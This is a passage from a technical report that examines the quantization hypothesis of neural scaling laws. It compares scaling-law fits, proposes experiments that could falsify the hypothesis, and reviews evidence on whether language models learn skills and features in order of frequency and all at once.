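| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has half the error of the Chinchilla law with one fewer constant, and its data exponent is tied to its parameter exponent. SoftQ has a lower error still. The Muennighoff law was at some disadvantage because the main comparison fixed its basic constants at their Chinchilla values and fitted only the two that control the discounts.

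This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, but weaker evidence for quanta. Any theory with a shared bottleneck would produce an interaction. Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed a law of this kind in 2020, without reference to skills:

L = ((M_c/M)^(α_M/α_D) + D_c/D)^(α_D)

Here M_c and D_c are constants, and the two exponents are free. If α_D equals α_M/(1 + α_M), this formula is SoftQ with ρ = 1 + α and no irreducible loss. Adding an irreducible loss would give it five constants, as many as SoftQ. That version would be the natural one to compare with SoftQ to test whether the tied exponents are correct, but it was left out of the comparison. The held-out test was also easy, since it extended the data by only a third.

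The fit doesn't determine α either. For an infinitely large model, the fitted SoftQ law has a data exponent of 0.125, which gives α = 0.14, and an irreducible loss of 0.31 nats per token. The Chinchilla fit put the irreducible loss at about 1.7 nats, though for different text. If we keep SoftQ's predicted losses at 100 and 400 million tokens but assume an irreducible loss of 1.7 nats, the data exponent doubles to 0.25 and α becomes 0.34. A fourfold range of data is too narrow to distinguish these two values of α, so 0.34, which happens to match Chinchilla, is no better supported than 0.14.

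### What would count against the hypothesis

In 2026, Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could now falsify the quantization hypothesis. A mismatch between the frequency and loss exponents would not do so, because it can have many causes. Quanta may differ in strength, in benefit, or in the number of parameters they need, and the irreducible loss or a finite list of quanta can also produce a mismatch. Adjusting for any of these is reasonable, but together the adjustments can fit almost any set of exponents.

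A match between the exponents wouldn't be conclusive either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the finding that under strong superposition, steeply falling feature frequencies give a width exponent near 2(s − 1), not s − 1. A slope of s = 1.6 could therefore produce an exponent of 1.2 or 0.6, depending on how the network stores its features. The paper argues that matching exponents are a reason to test a mechanism by changing the width or the feature statistics, but don't identify the mechanism by themselves.

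Experimenters could put the hypothesis at risk by setting the slope themselves and removing the adjustments beforehand. They could add invented facts of the same form to ordinary training text, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, with frequencies proportional to i^(−s). Each fact would take about the same capacity to store and reduce the loss by the same amount when it applies. The loss on the birthplace tokens would have a known floor near zero, because the text determines the answer. With s set to 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the parameter exponents on those tokens should be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the data exponents 0.17, 0.33 and 0.44. If the exponents did not change with s, frequency would not be setting them even in the case most favourable to the theory.

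SAEs trained on the same models could test the other link, since their error on those tokens should fall with dictionary size at the same three rates as the loss falls with parameters. For an equivalent test on natural text, researchers could resample a collection to make its rare topics rarer, train a family of models on each version, and predict the change in the exponents before measuring it. Neumann and Gros's temperature experiment in Connect Four was a similar test.

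## Are skills and features learned in order of frequency, and all at once?

The quantization model claims that networks learn common skills before rare ones and that they learn each skill all at once. Either claim could be true without the other. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments, for example, the error was lowest on the most common positions and rose gradually as positions became rarer, so the results showed an order but no abrupt steps.

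The scaling law depends on the order, not the steps. Suppose that after S training steps the remaining error on a skill of frequency p is some falling function g(pS). The total excess loss is then

p_1 g(p_1 S) + p_2 g(p_2 S) + …

If frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), this sum falls as S^(−α/(1+α)) whether g is a sudden step, an exponential (as in Hutter's model) or any other curve that falls fast enough. We therefore can't tell from the average loss whether skills are learned suddenly, and need evidence from individual tasks, features and tokens.

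### The order in which language models learn tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes an "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which says that language models learn skills in a stable order, with each skill coming after the ones it depends on. The paper tests this with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, turning "write" into "WRITING" combines forming the gerund with changing to capitals.

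The researchers ran these tasks on saved checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The models learned copying first, then changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge.

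This is good evidence for a shared order but doesn't reveal much about its cause, because it compares the models' orders with each other, not with skill frequencies. The orders for Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Skill frequencies presumably differ between those two datasets, so something besides frequency, such as difficulty, may keep the order stable. But the tasks may also be so basic that their frequencies rank similarly in both.

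The consistency also depends on how the paper defines learning. It dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. The paper attributes the drop to weak models, which can reach half of their best score early without being able to do the task. Each model also has only about 20 checkpoints for 91 tasks, so many tasks are recorded as learned at the same checkpoint. The paper puts all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end, so models that fail on the same hard tasks count as agreeing about them.

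### Prerequisites

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved the task of giving a word's first letter.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If a model forms gerunds and capitalises correctly 85% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it will get the composite of the two right only 72% of the time. The composite will then be below an 80% threshold that both components have passed, even if the model never needed the components to learn the composite.

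Artificial tasks give clearer evidence that some skills really do depend on others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies compositional multitask sparse parity, in which some inputs switch on several subtasks at once and the network must find the parity of all their bits together. Suppose two subtasks use three bits each out of 100. There are 161,700 possible sets of three bits but about 1.2 billion possible sets of six, so a network that has already found both triples has a much easier problem than one that starts from nothing. Minniti and colleagues summarise the lesson by saying that broad training provides the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A network trained on the narrow skill alone may learn it far more slowly, even though the skill is then more frequent in its data.

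The frequency explanation can account for some of this. A prerequisite is used whenever a skill that depends on it is used, so by definition it is at least as frequent as that skill. The quantization model therefore predicts that prerequisites are learned first.

That reply doesn't work for parity. Knowing only three of the six bits doesn't improve the prediction, so until the network has learned both triples, the only inputs that provide a training signal for either one are those that use it by itself. How often a quantum is useful therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and a single list of frequencies fixed before training can't capture that.

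### The Domino model

Competition between skills also affects when a network learns them. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, as the quantization model assumes, the rarer problem would have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the paper calls the Domino effect.

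They trace it to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that supplies a tenth of the gradient makes about a tenth of the progress. SignGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every parameter by the same amount. As long as the common skill's gradient is much larger than the rare skill's, it determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets full-size steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, falls between the two methods.

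The Domino model is the simplest version. In it, the network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The number learned is proportional to the number of steps S, so the excess loss falls as S^(−α), and the step exponent equals the parameter exponent. (Liu and colleagues write alpha for the rank exponent, which this report calls s.) With α = 0.34, the network has learned the thousandth skill after about 10,000 times as many steps as the first in the quantization model, and after 1,000 times as many in the Domino model.

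The table compares both models with results from earlier sections. The two language-model rows use the data exponent in place of the step exponent, because a model that sees each text once can take more steps only by using more data.

| Quantity | Quantization model | Domino model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, α = 0.4: learning time as a power of 1/p | 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Sparse parity, α = 0.4: step exponent | 0.29 | 0.40 | About 0.45 |
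| Chinchilla, original fit: data exponent | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues: data exponent | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The Domino model does better on three of the four rows, but the rows come from only two sets of experiments. In their own runs on multitask sparse parity, Liu and colleagues found that the exponents changed with Adam's settings and tended to lie between the two predictions for the settings that trained best.

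#### Between the two models

The intermediate results make sense in a more general model from the same paper, the Resource model. Let u_i be the unlearned share of skill i, which starts at 1. Skills compete for the parameters according to the size of their gradients:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

Here η is the learning speed and N_0 is the capacity lost to noise. The solution is u_i = C^(p_i), where C is a single number that falls from 1 towards 0 during training.

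The periods in which skills are learned therefore overlap a good deal. With α = 0.34, when the skill at rank n is half learned, the skill at rank n/2 is 83% learned and the skill at rank 2n is 24% learned. The network would learn skills strictly one after another only if each were far more frequent than the next, which in a power law is possible only near the top of the list. At rank 1,000, neighbouring skills differ in frequency by about 0.1%, so the network learns them at almost the same time.

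The time to half-learn skill n also follows from the solution. For α = 0.34 and large n, it is roughly

t_n ≈ (2.7 n + 0.69 N_0/p_n) / η

Without waste, learning time is proportional to n, as in the Domino model, even though the skills are no longer learned one at a time. The waste term is proportional to 1/p_n, as in the quantization model. It grows faster than n, so it eventually becomes the larger term if N_0 stays constant. On a scale where the initial gradients add up to 1, the two terms are equal at about rank 1,200 if N_0 is 0.1, and at about rank one million if N_0 is 0.01.

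The step exponent can drift from α towards α/(1+α) during a single run, and the point where this happens depends on the optimiser. Liu and colleagues found that N_0 rises with the learning rate and gradient noise. We therefore can't reliably infer the frequencies of skills from a measured step exponent without knowing the training set-up.

They also report a match with Chinchilla's parameter exponent, but it deserves less weight. In simulations with s = 1 and 1,000 skills that could interfere with one another, the exponent was about 0.34. They contrast this with the quantization model's exponent of zero at s = 1, but that value applies to an infinite list of skills. With only 1,000 skills, the formula given earlier for s = 1 gives a local slope of 0.33 when the network has learned 50 of them.

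### Following features through training

A direct test for features would record when each one appears during training and compare that with its frequency. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from before the first training step to the last, step 143,000. They then paired latents from successive checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

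New latents appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 latents in each model persisted through most of training. At step 1,000, 73% of these were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. The smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats per token at that point, compared with about 2.9 at the end. A simple classifier using only firing statistics from step 1,000 gave a future persistent latent a higher score than another latent about four times in five. The most useful statistics were the share of tokens on which a latent fired and how fully its firings covered those of narrower latents.

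This fits the idea that networks learn broad, common features first, but part of the early appearance results from how persistent latents were defined. To count as persistent, a latent had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start, so none could have appeared later than step 40,000.

Frequency also makes a latent easier to track, as Song and colleagues showed by comparing training runs. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at every checkpoint, so some rare latents may have "died" only because the next SAE divided the same activations differently.

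The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare features. Stecher and colleagues counted a latent as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens. The SAEs for the smaller model had 49,152 latents, of which 32 fired on each token, so the average latent fired on 0.065% of tokens. At most 6,400 latents, or 13% of the dictionary, could have reached the 0.5% threshold. By step 1,000 the model had trained on about two billion tokens, so a feature at that threshold would have appeared about ten million times. The study therefore compares very common features with extremely common ones, and the tail exponent does not depend on either group.

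Their results are mixed on whether features arrive all at once. At step 1,000, a persistent latent's firing pattern already resembled its final one, but its decoder direction was nearly random compared with the final direction and kept changing for most of training. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the final SAEs raised the smaller model's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing those latents entirely (0.90 nats). One interpretation is that the network learns early when a feature applies and only gradually learns what to do with it. But the language model's whole activation space also changes during training, so an old direction may fail in the final model even if that feature wasn't learned gradually.

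Crosscoders avoid the need to match latents between separately trained SAEs. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, with a separate decoder for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies them to pretraining checkpoints. The relative length of a latent's decoder directions indicates whether it belongs mainly to an earlier checkpoint, mainly to a later one, or to both. With enough checkpoints, researchers could test the frequency explanation by plotting when each latent's decoder direction first becomes substantial against how often the latent fires. They would still have to account for the crosscoder's own bias toward frequent features.

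### Sharp and smooth tokens

If language were like multitask sparse parity, the loss on a single token would stay high until the network learned the relevant quantum, and then drop. Michaud and colleagues looked for such drops in seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, measuring each model's loss on about ten million tokens.

The loss fell abruptly at one model size on some tokens and steadily over the whole range of sizes on others. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The distribution of losses also lacked the two peaks, one for learned tokens and one for unlearned tokens, expected under the simplest version of the quanta hypothesis. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

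Their polygenic explanation, that smooth tokens depend on several quanta, is plausible. Predicting the next word of a physics lecture may require grammar, the topic and a specific fact. Minniti and colleagues produced the effect deliberately with 32 tasks that each combined a private parity problem with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can determine the answer for half of the inputs and has to guess on the rest, so its average loss should be exactly half a bit. In the task they highlight, the loss levelled off near half a bit, then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared problem.

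With enough quanta per token, any smooth loss curve is consistent with each quantum being learned all at once. The parity experiment avoids this problem because the height of the plateau was known in advance. For a token of ordinary text, nobody can say beforehand how many quanta are needed to predict it or how much each should lower the loss.

Sharp curves are also less conclusive than they look. Each of the seven models is, on average, about 2.6 times the size of the one before, so a drop between neighbours could be a fairly gradual change that looks sudden because no sizes in between were tested. And a search through ten million tokens will find some striking curves by chance. If random variation between models produced a convincing drop on only one token in 10,000, the search would still find 1,000 examples.

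Michaud later checked this with versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. Many apparent jumps varied with the seed, so they can't be a simple effect of model size, and some of the sharp curves are probably noise. The result is still compatible with quanta, because a quantum near the limit of what a small network can learn might be learned under one seed but not another, much as random starting weights seemed to influence which parity subtasks a network learned. A missing quantum would raise the loss on every token that needs it, rather than scattering changes over unrelated tokens as noise would.

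Minniti and colleagues ran one test with a method that was not given the units beforehand. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples of converting numerals to English, such as 346 to "three hundred forty six". At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much the latest round of training had helped each prediction. They then split these estimates into factors, each of which covers a fixed set of predictions and changes over training in its own way.

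Of the 13 factors Minniti and colleagues recovered, three developed almost completely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others developed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. In a finer version with 22 factors, those that developed later tended to apply to fewer predictions, as the frequency explanation requires. The method did not force the factors to develop in short bursts, so their timing is evidence that skills are learned abruptly. However, the method assumed that each factor either applies to a prediction or doesn't. Number naming also follows a short list of rules, and Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that complex skills in natural language may develop gradually.

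### Whether the metric creates the jumps

A related dispute concerns "emergent abilities", tasks on which language models do no better than chance until some size and then improve quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often comes from how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its score is q^20. As q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the score rises from 1% to 12% to 36%, so steady progress on each token looks like a sudden ability. When Schaeffer et al. rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became much smoother.

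The implicit curriculum results use exact-match accuracy. To pass an 80% threshold, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.8 for a one-token answer but about 0.96 for a five-token answer. Tasks with longer answers will therefore tend to emerge later even if the model is learning them at the same rate. Words in capitals, for example, often split into more tokens. Some of the order shared by all ten models may therefore reflect answer length.

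The argument is weaker against quanta, because the quantization model concerns the loss on single tokens, which is not an all-or-nothing score. On sparse parity, that loss drops sharply for each subtask. Averaging can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding sharp drops. In Minniti and colleagues' experiment with 64 parity problems, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on one problem. A smooth average and a sharp exact-match score are therefore each compatible with both gradual and sudden learning.

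### Telling steps from smooth learning

Most of these problems don't apply to a weaker form of the quanta hypothesis, without the single power law, the fixed order or the assumption of one quantum per token. In this form, much of what a network learns still consists of separate mechanisms, each of which it acquires over a short part of training. The alternative is that the network improves gradually at everything throughout training, and researchers impose any division into skills.

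Shared timing would be the most useful evidence. If 500 tokens depend on one mechanism, their losses should all drop within the same short stretch of training. With another seed, the drop might come earlier or later, but the same 500 losses should still drop together. If learning is smooth, there is no reason to expect the same groups across seeds. The test also works for tokens that need several mechanisms, since each of their smaller drops should coincide with a drop in some larger group. Researchers would have to form the groups with one set of seeds and check them with another, because otherwise the groups could be coincidences.

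Saving checkpoints more often would help distinguish sudden drops in loss from gradual ones that look sudden because the checkpoints are too far apart. If a mechanism takes 500 training steps to form, saving the model every 50 steps instead of every 1,000 should show a loss curve that is flat, falls for about 500 steps and is flat again. If learning is smooth, the curve would also fall before and after the apparent jump.

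A further check is to remove a mechanism from the trained network. The loss on its group of tokens should return to roughly the level before the drop, and the loss on other tokens should change little unless they also use the mechanism. If removing any one part instead raised the loss slightly on nearly all tokens, the network would have no separate mechanisms of the required kind. It would make sense to count how often each mechanism applies, and to ask whether the common ones were learned first, only if such groups of tokens exist.
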